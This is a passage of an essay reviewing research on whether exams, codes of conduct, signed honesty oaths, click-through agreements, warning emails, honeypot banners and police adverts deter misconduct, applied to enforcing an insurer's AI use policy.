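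A bigger problem is that, in any one year, advisers who took the older exam had been qualified for longer. Firms dismiss many advisers after misconduct, so by 2015 the worst of the older group may already have left the industry while the worst of the newer group were still working, which would make the older exam look more effective. But advisers who have been in the job longer also have more clients who might complain, which would make it look less effective. Comparing people who qualified just before the change with people who qualified just after it would largely remove both problems.

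Kowaleski and colleagues accounted for several of these differences, including gender and formative career experiences, according to Ethics Unwrapped. They also considered whether the two exams had let different kinds of people into the profession, and concluded that this was not the whole explanation.

The exam study's design is still much better than the usual comparison of people who chose extra training with people who did not. Camarda (2017) made that kind of comparison and found fewer misconduct disclosures among Florida securities salespeople who held a professional designation such as certified financial planner. These designations require more education and impose stricter ethical duties, but the salespeople who pursue them may have been more conscientious to start with. In the exam study, both groups had to take whichever version was in force, so the estimate of one-fourth deserves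 some weight, though it depends on one change to one exam.

### Having a code and enforcing it

An acceptable-use policy is more like a company's code of conduct than an exam. Kaptein and Schwartz, in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, define a business code as a formal document that guides the behaviour of managers and employees on multiple issues. They call rules on a single subject, such as private use of the company's internet connection, "sub-codes", and the insurer's two-page AI policy would be one. A sub-code can give a general code some practical content, or undermine it by contradicting it.

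Kaptein and Schwartz found 79 empirical studies of whether codes of conduct work, and the results varied widely. Codes were effective in 35% of the studies, the relationship was weak in 16%, there was no significant relationship in 33%, and results were mixed in 14%. One study found that codes could be counterproductive. These percentages are a poor guide to how well codes work on average, because they count a tiny survey the same as a large one and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

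The way researchers measured success explains much of the disagreement. About 61% of the studies asked people for their impressions, and questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods. In one survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their own company's code. Only four studies used more or less objective data. The most elaborate, by Mathews, looked at 485 US manufacturers and the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980. Companies with codes did slightly better, but the difference was not significant.

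Even objective data can mislead when companies decide for themselves whether to adopt a code. Kaptein and Schwartz point out that a company under threat of legal action has more reason to write one. Codes would then be most common among companies in trouble, and could look useless even if they helped. Following one company over time avoids comparing it with others, but makes it harder to tell whether the code caused any change. A study by Kaptein and Wempe found that damage to company vehicles at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport fell by 25% in the six months after a new code came in. There was no comparable airport without a code, and the novelty may not have worn off after six months. Kaptein has also helped more than 40 companies develop codes as a consultant, which gives him an interest in finding that they work.

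A few laboratory experiments isolate the effect of a written rule. Hegarty and Sims had 165 business students decide whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated marketing job. Students who received a letter from the company president supporting ethical behaviour made more ethical choices than those whose letter did not mention ethics. Laczniak and Inderrieden had students work through a manager's in-tray and found that codes of conduct affected their decisions only when the codes came with sanctions.

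Another experiment, by Ford and colleagues, tested whether a company's code could counter pressure from a boss. Participants imagined that their superior had made a large error in a profit forecast and wanted them to sign the false version and destroy the real figures. Some also learned that the company's code granted amnesty to anyone who told the truth to the boss's own superior. Their decisions differed by only 3% from those of participants whose code had no such provision. Ford and colleagues concluded that codes are not very effective. Kaptein and Schwartz reply that the experiment shows only that a manager has more influence than a code. The two interpretations have similar practical implications for a company that plans to rely on a code. If a claims manager at the insurer tells staff to clear the backlog by Friday however they can, staff will probably follow that instruction over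 the policy requiring a person to read each letter.

*Good apples in good barrels* notes that meta-analyses link strong enforcement of ethical codes to less unethical behaviour, though they draw on a limited number of studies. It also reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. A strict AI policy may therefore have less effect on the least scrupulous users than on those already inclined to behave well.

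Kaptein (2011), in *Toward Effective Codes*, tried to separate having a code from what a company does with it. He considered the code's content, how often and how well the company communicated it, and whether senior and local managers put it into practice. A statistical model that included all these factors accounted for 32% of the variation in observed unethical behaviour. The existence of a code on its own accounted for very little, and under some conditions codes were counterproductive. The 32% measures how closely differences in behaviour between companies were associated with differences in these factors, not how much misconduct fell. A well-managed company may communicate its code clearly and have honest staff for the same reasons.

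Not every study finds that sanctions help. Farrell and colleagues surveyed 545 employees and 25 managers at eight companies and found no discernible link between having a code and consistent behaviour among staff. They also asked about sanctions and how the code was distributed. Eight companies are too few to rule out a useful effect, but the study is a reason not to treat the case for enforcement as settled.

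Kaptein and Schwartz quote an older objection from Ladd, that the people who most need a code will ignore it and everybody else already knows how to behave. The objection leaves out careless users and people who have not made up their minds, such as the new advisers who responded to the ethics exam. It is mostly right about users who know the rule and profit from breaking it, unless the company checks what they do. The insurer could adopt its two-page policy in an afternoon, but reading a sample of the logs every week and acting on what it finds would take staff and money.

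### Harassment training for managers and for employees

Training can also make things worse, as the page shown after a phishing click apparently did at one large company. Sexual harassment training in the US is a second example. By 1997, three-quarters of American companies had mandatory programmes that told employees what the law forbids and how to complain, according to Dobbin and Kalev (2020). In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that companies could use such measures to protect themselves in harassment cases, which gave them a reason to run the courses whether or not they worked.

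Surveys of federal workers, which had no control group, gave an early sign that harassment training might not reduce harassment. Hardly any workers had received training in 1980, but three-quarters had by 1987. The share of women who reported at least one of six specific forms of harassment in the previous two years was 42% in both 1980 and 1987, and 44% in 1994.

Dobbin and Kalev (2019), in *The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs*, measured the effect of these programmes indirectly, through the share of women in management. Women often leave their jobs after harassment, so a programme that reduces it should raise that share. Complaint counts can mislead, because training may teach people to recognise harassment and so increase the number of complaints. They surveyed 805 private employers in 2002 about when they had introduced each programme, and matched the answers to a yearly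 government census of their workforces going back to 1971. They then estimated how the share of women managers changed after a workplace adopted a programme, allowing for its other personnel policies and for trends in its state and industry.

Training for managers had good results. In workplaces where women held fewer than 6.7% of management jobs, the number of white women in management rose by an estimated 16% after the training began. In workplaces where women held more than 37.5% of those jobs, the numbers of black, Hispanic and Asian-American women in management each rose by 14% to 16%. These are relative increases from low starting points. If a group held 2% of management jobs, a 16% increase would bring it to about 2.3%.

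Training for ordinary employees had none of these benefits. On average, the share of white women in management fell after the training began, mainly in the workplaces that already had the most women managers.

Dobbin and Kalev attribute the difference to the courses' content. Courses for managers usually teach them to spot trouble and intervene, treating them as allies of the victim. Employees are usually given a list of forbidden acts and punishments, and are treated as suspects. In earlier experiments, men who scored high on a scale of likelihood to harass often scored even higher after the second kind of course.

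The study did not test this explanation directly. Managers also have more power to stop harassment than their subordinates, so the same course might have worked better on them regardless of its content. Dobbin and Kalev did test one other explanation, that manager training merely signals a company's support for equality. If that were true, diversity training for managers should have had a similar effect, but it did not.

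The share of women in management is also an indirect measure of harassment, because hiring and promotion affect it too. Employers had to recall in 2002 what they had introduced years or decades earlier. A company may also have introduced employee training after an incident that was already driving women out, which would make the training appear to have caused the decline. The results give good reason to doubt that a list of prohibitions helps, but weaker reason to believe that it does harm.

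Formal complaint procedures did no better than employee training. They brought no general gain for women in management, and in workplaces with few women managers, the shares of black, Hispanic and Asian-American women fell after the procedures were introduced. Earlier surveys suggest a reason, since formal complaints rarely led to the transfer or removal of the harasser, and in one survey of federal workers, 66% of women who filed a complaint faced retaliation. As with a code of conduct, having a complaint procedure therefore doesn't guarantee that a company enforces its rules.

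### Why an exam might work where a yearly course does not

The yearly security course in San Diego had no measurable benefit, but extra ethics questions in a licensing exam apparently reduced misconduct for years. Several differences between the course and the exam could explain the different results, and the exam study tested only some of them.

The most obvious explanation is the high stakes. People who fail the Series 66 cannot become advisers by that route, so they can't just skim the material for ten seconds. In terms of Cranor's steps, an exam makes people much more likely to read and understand the rules. The study did not test whether the stakes matter, because they were the same for both versions of the exam.

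Some evidence suggests that timing matters. Advisers take the exam before they start work, while a yearly course interrupts people who already have habits and a backlog of work. The least experienced advisers responded most strongly, which fits this explanation, but nobody randomly assigned people to take the exam early or late in their careers, and the study did not compare a single exam with a yearly course.

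An exam can also reduce misconduct through selection, by keeping out people who will not learn the rules, even if it changes nobody who passes. But dishonest candidates can learn the correct answers, and the study could not show whether having an exam at all keeps them out, because it compared only people who had passed one version of the exam or the other.

An organisation could copy some of this for access to an AI system. The insurer might require new claims handlers to pass a demanding exam before they first use the unfiltered version. The penalties for misconduct would be harder to copy. An adviser who commits misconduct can lose their job and get an entry in a database that any future client or employer can search. A claims handler who loses access to one AI system may be able to open another on a phone.

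## Signed promises: a test of 21 honesty oaths

Signed promises cost less than exams, and organisations collect them routinely. Every company in the Fortune Global 500 has a code of conduct that new staff must sign, according to Cagala, Glogowsky and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment requests do not affect truth-telling in laboratory and online experiments*. The form that the insurer's claims handlers sign is such a promise. Signing it teaches a handler little and doesn't raise the chance of being caught breaking it, so if the signature works, it probably does so by making a breach feel worse.

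Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea, reported in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. They recruited 21,506 people in the UK and US through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and gave them a chance to cheat on a tax.

### The tax game

In each of four rounds, participants had 30 seconds to sort numbers into odd and even, and they earned a penny for every second left. They then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. The average income was 49p, so a typical participant could gain about 17p by reporting no income.

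The researchers knew what each person had earned, so they could detect every lie. Their main measure was tax compliance, which is reported income as a percentage of actual income. According to a preprint of the study, *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (2024), 44 researchers proposed 98 ideas for oaths and voted to narrow them down to 20, and the team added a plain oath for comparison. The software randomly assigned roughly 1,000 people to each of the 21 oaths and to a control group with no oath.

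Average compliance in the control group was 82.3%. In this group, 31.3% of members under-reported their income, including 9.4% who reported none, and the Red Cross lost 21.9% of the tax due.

Average compliance was higher with all 21 oaths. For ten of them, the gain was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and ranged from 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The average gain across all the oaths was 3.9 points. The share of people who cheated fell from 31% to about 25%, a relative fall of about a fifth, slightly less than the apparent effect of the extra ethics questions in the advisers' exam.

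The table shows the control group and six of the oaths.

| Oath | Average compliance | People who under-reported | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Plain promise of "honest information in this study" | 85.0% | 27.5% | 18.1% |
| Promise of honesty "when reporting my final income from the sorting task" | 89.7% | 18.5% | 11.6% |
| Plain promise, plus "misreporting is forbidden in this study" | 89.4% | 21.5% | 12.0% |
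| Plain promise, plus a statement that dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Plain promise, sworn "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% | 18.5% |
| Plain promise, made "to earn the trust of my fellow citizens" | 82.7% | 28.8% | 21.2% |

The best oath, which mentioned the income report, cut the lost tax by 47%. Its gain was 8.5 points in a statistical model and 7.4 points in the table's simple averages. The best result among 21 oaths is probably also partly luck. When Zickfeld and colleagues corrected for that, the model's estimate also fell to 7.4 points.

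### What the better oaths had in common

The most effective oaths named the act in question or stated the rule, while the least effective appealed to honour, character, empathy or trust. Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that a vague oath lets people cheat and still think of themselves as honest. Someone who has promised "honest information" can decide that this meant the questionnaire, but not if they have promised to report their income from the sorting task honestly. At the insurer, "I will use the system responsibly" would be a vague promise and "I have read this letter to the end" a specific one.

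The evidence that specific wording helps is only suggestive. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 20 other oaths did significantly better than the plain one, and the plain one did not do significantly better than no oath. The study also had no group that read the same sentences without promising anything, so telling people that misreporting was forbidden might have worked just as well as having them promise not to do it.

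Timing also made a difference. Compliance averaged 87.4% among people who took an oath immediately before reporting their income, 85.0% among those who took it before the sorting task, and 82.3% in the control group, so a few minutes of sorting numbers seems to have cut the gain roughly in half. The researchers consider the difference between the two timings too small to matter because it is below the threshold of about 5 points that they set in advance, but the average effect of the oaths is below that threshold too. The delay matters more for an attestation that a user signs once when applying for access, as in OpenAI's vetting programme for cyber models, because the first temptation may come months later.

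Half of the people who got an oath had to retype it and the other half only ticked a box. Overall, the method made almost no difference. The best oath produced a gain of 12.6 points when people retyped it and 5.0 when they ticked the box, but with 21 oaths to compare, a few such gaps will appear by chance.

No group reliably predicted which oaths would work. The researchers asked the study's collaborators, other behavioural scientists, lay people, finance and insurance workers, and three AI models to predict each oath's effect. The correlation between predicted and actual effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, ranged from 0.07 to 0.18 and was never statistically significant. It was lowest for the collaborators, who had helped to choose the oaths. They and the other scientists were better at judging the size of the effects, with average errors of 3.5 and 4.0 points,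 compared with more than 8 for lay people and finance workers. But an error of 3.5 points is nearly as large as the average effect. A compliance officer who chooses the wording of an attestation by instinct is unlikely to predict its effect any better.

### Signing at the top of the form

An earlier and more famous result about signatures turned out to be wrong. In 2012, Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people are more honest if they sign a statement of truthfulness at the top of a form, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Their evidence came from two small laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Customers who signed at the top reported driving 10.3% more miles, which the researchers took as a sign of honesty, since lower mileage can mean cheaper insurance. The change cost nothing, and governments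 around the world put time and effort into adopting it.

All five authors then helped overturn the result. With two other researchers, they reported six new experiments with 5,794 people, including a close repeat of one of the original laboratory experiments, in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). None found a benefit from signing first, and neither had an earlier trial by a UK local authority. Kristal and colleagues also noticed that the insurer's two groups of customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which random assignment should have prevented.

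Anonymous researchers examined the published insurance data, and in 2021 the research-methods blog Data Colada set out their evidence that someone had fabricated it. Customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles between readings as 1,000, and nobody had driven more than 50,000. Customers had often rounded their earlier readings but never seemed to round the later ones. Half of the earlier readings were near-copies of the other half, in a different font. Nobody could tell from the data who had fabricated it. The journal withdrew the paper that year, as Retraction Watch's *Highly criticized paper on dishonesty retracted* reports. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* later raised concerns about one of the laboratory experiments too.

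The failed replications compared signing first with signing last, and Kristal and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about signing versus not signing, so the affair does not show that promises are useless. It does justify a close look at who ran the later research. Mazar and Ariely are also among the tax-game study's many authors. That study is better protected against the same problem, because the team registered its plans in advance, only Zickfeld had access to the data while the study was under way, and the data are now public.

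### Promises that made no difference

In other experiments, signatures have done less to reduce cheating. Cagala and colleagues had almost 700 people draw a random number on a computer and report it. In the laboratory version, reporting a five earned €5 and any other number earned nothing. Some participants first signed a declaration that acknowledged "the principles of ethically sound behavior", and others signed one that threatened exclusion from future experiments. About 32% cheated, whether they had signed the first declaration, the second or neither.

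This result can be reconciled with the tax game. Both declarations were vague, with no mention of reporting the number, and laboratory participants signed early, before a 15-minute survey on another subject. The experiment also divided 700 people among several groups, so it could easily have missed a fall of four percentage points in the share who cheated, which is about what the plain oath achieved.

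Two studies of real exams are more worrying, because the students had something to lose. *Does Commitment to a No-Cheating Rule Affect Academic Cheating?* (Rincke, Cagala and Glogowsky, 2019) measured copying by checking whether students' multiple-choice answers resembled their neighbours' answers more than those of students sitting elsewhere. Students who had signed a no-cheating declaration copied more, and the increase came from those of below-average ability. The researchers suggest that the request made honesty seem less normal, and that some students resented it. *Do academic honesty statements work?* (Alm, Button and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment, found no significant difference in exam results between students who were given an honesty statement and those who were not. Exam results are a crude measure of cheating, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

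Promises did much better in a university cafeteria. In *Promises on the go*, German students received €4, and 63% kept a promise to pay back at least half, although there was no penalty for breaking it. In a control group that simply chose whether to return money, 22% did. In a second experiment, students were asked to stamp a postcard and mail it back within a week. Of those who promised to do so, 54% returned it, compared with 52% when the request left out the word "promise". Agreeing to one specific act may therefore matter more than solemn language, which fits the poor results of swearing "upon my honor".

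On average, oaths had a larger effect in earlier experiments than in the tax game. *Committed (dis)honesty* (2024), a meta-analysis also led by Zickfeld, covered 124 results and estimated an average effect of 0.27 standard deviations, or as little as 0.14 after a correction for journals' tendency to publish successes. The effect in the tax game was 0.09.

### Clicking "I agree"

Users accept most AI policies by clicking a button, which requires much less thought than retyping a sentence. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, asked 543 undergraduates to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. About 74% accepted the privacy policy without opening it. Everyone had to go through the terms of service, which would take about 16 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, with a median of 14. Ninety-three percent agreed to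 the terms, and 98% missed clauses under which NameDrop would share their data with employers and US intelligence and take their first-born child as payment.

Older people behaved similarly. In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. Of these, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms that required them to hand over a kidney or other "redundant organ".

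People in a study may take less care than with a real account, and anyone who noticed the organ clause could assume that no court would enforce it. But real behaviour is no more encouraging. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study that tracked more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites and found that fewer than 0.2% opened the terms. They also describe an experiment by Steinfeld in which almost 80% of people ticked the box without opening a linked policy. Others, who saw the 451-word text on the screen, spent close to a minute on it, which is about half the time needed to read it properly but far more than most people spend on a linked policy.

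Clicking "I agree" therefore fails mainly at reading, the second of Cranor's steps, and users cannot feel bound by a rule they have never seen. The insurer could avoid this by showing one specific sentence on the screen when a handler opens a medical file. However, handlers may no longer read it the hundredth time, given how quickly the hospital staff in San Diego closed their training pages.

### Asking people not to use AI

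Researchers who run online surveys also have to enforce a rule against AI use, because they want answers from people, not chatbots. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 720 Prolific workers into nine groups and paid them to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated AI use with a program trained to recognise machine-written summaries. The estimate was 27.6% with no restrictions and 24.0% when workers were directly asked not to use AI, a difference that could be due to chance. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers also showed the abstract as an image, so that workers could not copy the text.

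Asking people directly not to use ChatGPT had a much larger effect on what they admitted than on what they did. Without the request, 15.8% said they had used it, compared with 3.0% of those asked not to. Each group had only about 80 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that some workers responded to the rule by hiding their use. The request did reduce use somewhat across the whole experiment, from an estimated 24% to about 19%, averaged over the groups with and without technical obstacles.

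The models and the workers' habits have changed since 2023. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a similar test in mid-2025 and found no sign of AI use among 50 Prolific workers they had asked to avoid it. But fewer than 10% of the Prolific workers who weren't asked to avoid AI had used it, or at most four in a group of 50, so the request had little to prevent. More than 80% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used AI, but the researchers did not test the request there.

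### What the tax game left out

That gap between two websites is a reason for caution in applying the oath results elsewhere. Zickfeld and colleagues recruited only from Prolific, and about two-thirds of the people in the control group were honest without any oath. The stakes were also tiny, and the study did not vary them. An oath that stops someone from lying for 17p may not stop a claims handler who could save an afternoon's work.

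Using an AI system may weaken a promise, because people may be less honest when a machine does the reporting. In one set of experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), 95% of people were honest when they reported a die roll themselves, about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules for reporting it, and about 50% when they chose the data to train the machine on. None of them had taken an oath, so the experiments do not show whether one would have helped.

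The best oath in the tax game cut the share of people who reported no income at all from 9.4% to 4.8%. These people were the closest the game came to malicious misusers, but I would class them as knowing misusers, because they joined to earn a little money rather than to take it from the Red Cross, and cheated when they saw an opportunity. Malicious misusers are already prepared to lie, so a signature will rarely stop them, though it may later help prove that they knew the rule.

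## Warnings to hospital staff and to computer intruders

A promise has to work before anyone breaks the rule, but an organisation that checks its logs can also act afterwards by telling people it has noticed what they did. In the Swiss phishing trial, an email sent the morning after a mistake worked about as well as a lesson, but those employees had mostly been careless. Other researchers have tested warnings on hospital staff who looked at records they had no reason to see and on intruders who had broken into computers, whose conduct was more deliberate.

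### An email on the night of the breach

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial at a large academic medical centre. The centre forbids employees to open the records of relatives, friends, colleagues or acquaintances without written authorisation. Between January 1 and July 31, 2018, its monitoring system flagged 444 medical professionals who had opened the record of a patient they were not treating and had no permission to see. The centre emailed a warning to 219 of them the same night and did not contact the other 225. Later checks confirmed that all the flagged cases were real breaches. Most of these people probably knew they were breaking the rules, since medical staff know that records are confidential, though some may have thought that a relative's record was an exception.

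Besides reminding the employee of the rule, the sample email in MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, named the patient and the date and said that the hospital could find no clear work-related purpose for the access. It added that the Privacy Office was "now investigating this access as a potential privacy breach" and gave the employee five days to answer questions. The centre took no disciplinary action during the trial, to avoid distorting the results, and disciplined all the offenders afterwards.

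Only four of the 219 warned employees (about 2%) were caught again by the end of July, compared with 90 of the 225 in the unwarned control group (40%). The difference is 38 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32 to 45, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Those 90 employees committed 326 further breaches, an average of 3.6 each.

The centre tracked everyone until July 31, so it followed people flagged in early January for almost seven months but people flagged in late July for only a few days. The four repeat breaches in the warned group came 20 to 70 days after the first. In the control group, 27% of the repeats came within ten days and 17% after more than 90. The effect seems to have lasted for months, but the trial was too short to show whether it would last a year.

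Jiang and colleagues describe the email as 95% effective, a figure based on the share of people who offended again. The email could not prevent the first breach, which had already happened. Counting first breaches too, warned employees averaged 1.02 breaches and the others 2.45, a reduction of 58%. Even that figure overstates the warning's benefit where a single breach can do serious damage.

### Reasons to doubt the hospital result

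It is unclear whether the trial was randomised. Its subtitle is "A Nonrandomized Controlled Trial", but Jiang and colleagues write that the centre selected the warned employees at random, and the trial is registered as randomised. Neither the paper nor the registration explains how the centre made the selection. Jiang and colleagues do not compare the two groups' jobs or experience, so readers cannot check whether the groups were alike. A manager who chose whom to warn might have left out the worst offenders, perhaps to build a case against them. But to explain the whole gap, the manager would have had to put nearly all the future repeat offenders in the unwarned group.

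The registration offers little reassurance. It describes the trial in the past tense and gives the final group sizes, so someone wrote it after the results were in. Decentrialz's *The Effectiveness of Email Alerting on Reducing Employees' Unauthorized Access*, another copy of the registration, dates the last update to February 2022, two months after the analysis ended. The registered outcome also differed from the reported one, counting only breaches within 12 weeks of the first. Applying that limit would exclude the 56 control-group breaches that came after 90 days but still leave up to 270 in that group, compared with four in the intervention group.

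The paper's statistics paragraph also shows a sign of careless editing. It describes a comparison of Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which has nothing to do with this trial and presumably came from another paper. The mistake doesn't affect the counts of offenders, which are too simple to need elaborate statistics.

Culbertson, one of the three authors, was chief executive and co-founder of Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to medical records and sponsored the trial. The company promoted the 95% figure in a press release, *On-the-Spot Intervention 95% Effective in Reducing Healthcare Employees’ Unauthorized Access to PHI* (2022). Researchers at two universities analysed the data, but they received it without names and could not trace any case to a person. Repeating the trial independently at another hospital would cost little and would settle most of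 these doubts.

The trial also counted only the breaches that the monitoring system detected. The system monitored both groups, but only the warned employees knew that it had detected their breaches. A warned nurse who still wanted to see a record could have asked a colleague on the patient's team to look. At the control group's rate, about 88 of the warned employees would have offended again, so 84 of them would have had to get around the system for evasion to explain the result. Some may have done so, but it is hard to believe that 84 did.

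More plausibly, the result shows only that warned employees tend not to return to the same patient's record. In the control group, 313 of the 326 repeat breaches involved the same patient as the first, as did all four in the warned group, so the trial mostly measured whether people kept going back to one record, perhaps that of a former partner or a sick colleague. Only 13 of the control group's repeat breaches involved a different patient, and a handful of people could have committed all of them. That is too little evidence to show that a warned employee would also leave other patients' records alone.

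The trial supports deterrence but does not prove that fear of punishment caused the result. The email must have sharply raised the perceived chance of punishment, because it showed that the hospital could see who had opened individual records. But it also restated the rule and may have caused embarrassment. Separating these effects would require a third group that received only a reminder of the rule. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy*, a survey of 303 employees at a Taiwanese medical centre, found that the certainty and severity of sanctions both predicted whether staff intended to comply. That fits the deterrence explanation, but the survey did not measure behaviour.

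The trial also does not measure how well the threat of detection prevents a first breach, because all 444 employees had already broken a written rule while a monitoring system was running. It is unknown how many of their colleagues had refrained because of the rule or the monitoring.

### Warning banners on decoy computers

A warning can reach an unidentified intruder through a message on the computer they have entered. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, using honeypots, which are decoy computers that contain nothing of value and exist only so that researchers can watch what intruders do. Some honeypots showed intruders a banner after they entered, warning that certain activities were illegal and could lead to prosecution, while the others showed no banner. The first experiment used 86 computers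 and recorded 1,058 intrusions, and the second used 502 computers and recorded 3,768.

The results differed by outcome:

- Leaving: the banner did not make intruders leave immediately.
- Coming back: computers with the banner had about as many repeat intrusions as computers without it.
- Length of stay: intruders spent less time on computers with the banner. START's *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers*, a summary from a research consortium that helped to fund the work, puts the increase in the probability of ending a session sooner at more than 20%.

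Criminologists call the third result restrictive deterrence: offenders limit what they do to reduce the risk of punishment but do not give up the offence. A shorter visit may do less damage. Maimon gives the hypothetical example of an intruder who stays for five minutes instead of ten, but five minutes is still long enough to copy a valuable file. On repeat visits, the banner had less effect on computers with a large bandwidth. These were probably more useful to an intruder, so this fits the idea that a bigger benefit outweighs the same threat.

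Later experiments on what intruders did during their visits had inconsistent results. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, tested a message saying the computer was under surveillance. It made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits and during later visits, according to the research review in *System Trespasser Behavior after Exposure to Warning Messages* (Howell, Maimon and colleagues, 2017). A further study by Maimon and others found that a banner had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the system or changed its file permissions, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. Howell and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jones in which a moral appeal reduced intruders' activity, while a legal threat and a vague threat increased it.

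A warning may also teach intruders to be more careful. In the slides *Evidence Based Cyber Security*, Maimon reports an experiment that combined surveillance banners with visible monitoring software. Among 190 of the decoys, intruders tried to hide their traces on 57% of those with neither measure and on 78% of those with both. In another group of decoys, there was no significant difference between computers with and without the banner. If the first result is real, a threat can make misuse harder to detect without making it rarer. Some of the online workers whom researchers asked not to use AI seem to have reacted the same way.

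A more basic problem with all these experiments is that many intrusions are the work of automated programs, which the threat of prosecution cannot deter. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) notes that critics have faulted the banner studies for failing to distinguish programs from people. If most of the visitors were programs, the banner might have deterred many of the humans while barely changing the totals. The banner could also seem more effective than it was, since unexpected text might make a badly written program stop early, which would look like a shorter human visit.

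Signs that an administrator was present had a much larger effect than warning text. In another experiment reported in Maimon's slides, 251 decoys appeared to have different users logged in. Computers with nobody logged in had an average of 18.5 intrusions each. The average was 23.8 when one ordinary user seemed to be logged in, but 4.3 when that user was an administrator, who could notice intruders and lock them out. It was almost the same, 4.4, when nine ordinary users seemed to be logged in alongside the administrator. Some of the intruders may again have been programs that check for an administrator before continuing, but whoever wrote such a program evidently cared about being noticed. Intrusions were more than three-quarters lower with an administrator than with nobody logged in, which suggests that intruders can be deterred, but that a standard legal notice does not convince them that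 anyone is watching.

### Police adverts for would-be attackers

Warnings might work better on people who have not yet started committing computer crimes. A denial-of-service attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell such attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, and many of their customers are young people who play video games. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal.

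*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured the adverts' effect using a network of decoy servers that records attacks around the world. It compared the growth of attacks on UK targets with growth elsewhere, especially in the US, where nobody saw the adverts. With attacks in each country indexed to 100 in June 2016, the 2017 trend lines had slopes of 3.2 for the UK and 5.3 for the US. During the campaign, the US slope rose to 6.8, while growth in the UK stopped, with a slope of −0.1. Attacks on France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Poland also kept rising until police closed a large booter in April 2018. The UK total stayed flat until August, two months after the adverts ended, then jumped and began to grow again.

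The researchers could see only the victims' locations, so they had to assume that many attackers choose targets in their own country. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite some support for this assumption from one booter's leaked records, in which 731 of 1,521 attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands.

Other events may have contributed to the change. On December 19, 2017, days before the adverts began, a UK court gave a 19-year-old a suspended sentence for offences connected with a booter, and Collier and colleagues estimate that UK attacks were 20% lower for the next three weeks. Moneva and Leukfeldt add that police were visiting potential offenders at home in the same period. People who are visited learn that the police know their name and address, much as employees learned from the hospital's email that they had been identified. The adverts also had a small audience at first. In January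 2018 Google showed them about 12,700 times, and people clicked on them 517 times.

Moneva and Leukfeldt then tested whether the result held elsewhere. They studied seven advert campaigns in six European countries in 2021 and 2022 and compared each country with similar ones that had no campaign. The data came from the same network of decoys and included about two million attacks.

| Campaign | Estimated change in attacks | Statistically significant? |
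|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, first | +6% | No |
| Netherlands, second | +30% | Yes |
| Denmark | −27% | No |
| Finland | +14% | No |
| Norway | −7% | No |
| Portugal | −36% | Yes |
| Sweden | +3% | No |

The number of attacks varies so much from week to week that the method can produce a large apparent rise or fall by chance. The 30% rise in attacks on the Netherlands is therefore weak evidence that a police advert increased them, and the Portuguese result deserves little trust either. For the same reason, the study cannot rule out a useful effect. Some of the adverts also differed from the British ones, appealing to the viewer's friends instead of threatening punishment. Moneva and Leukfeldt conclude that police should not justify the campaigns on their effectiveness alone.

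If the British adverts worked, they may have done so mostly by correcting a mistake rather than through fear. Collier and colleagues argue that booter customers share a belief that the attacks do little harm and are practically legal, and that the adverts undermined this belief among newcomers. Krebs on Security (2020) reports a similar view from Clayton, who co-wrote the study, that many booters claim to be lawful and would-be customers are eager to believe them. If this is right, the people the adverts stopped resembled the new financial advisers who responded to extra ethics questions, and customers who already knew that the attacks were illegal may have carried on as before.

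Closing the services had a clearer effect. When the FBI seized 15 booter web addresses and arrested three operators in December 2018, attacks worldwide were about 32% lower than expected for ten weeks. The closure of a forum section where booters advertised preceded a fall of about 30% for 13 weeks. These measures make an attack harder to buy, whatever the customer thinks of the law, although they may also frighten some customers. Their effects are temporary. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a later global operation against booters in *Assessing the Aftermath*. In a summary of that work, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), the researchers expect the market to be pushed back "wave after wave" but never eliminated. Police now combine closures with advertising. The National Crime Agency launched a new set of Google adverts on the day it announced the seizure of 27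 more booters.

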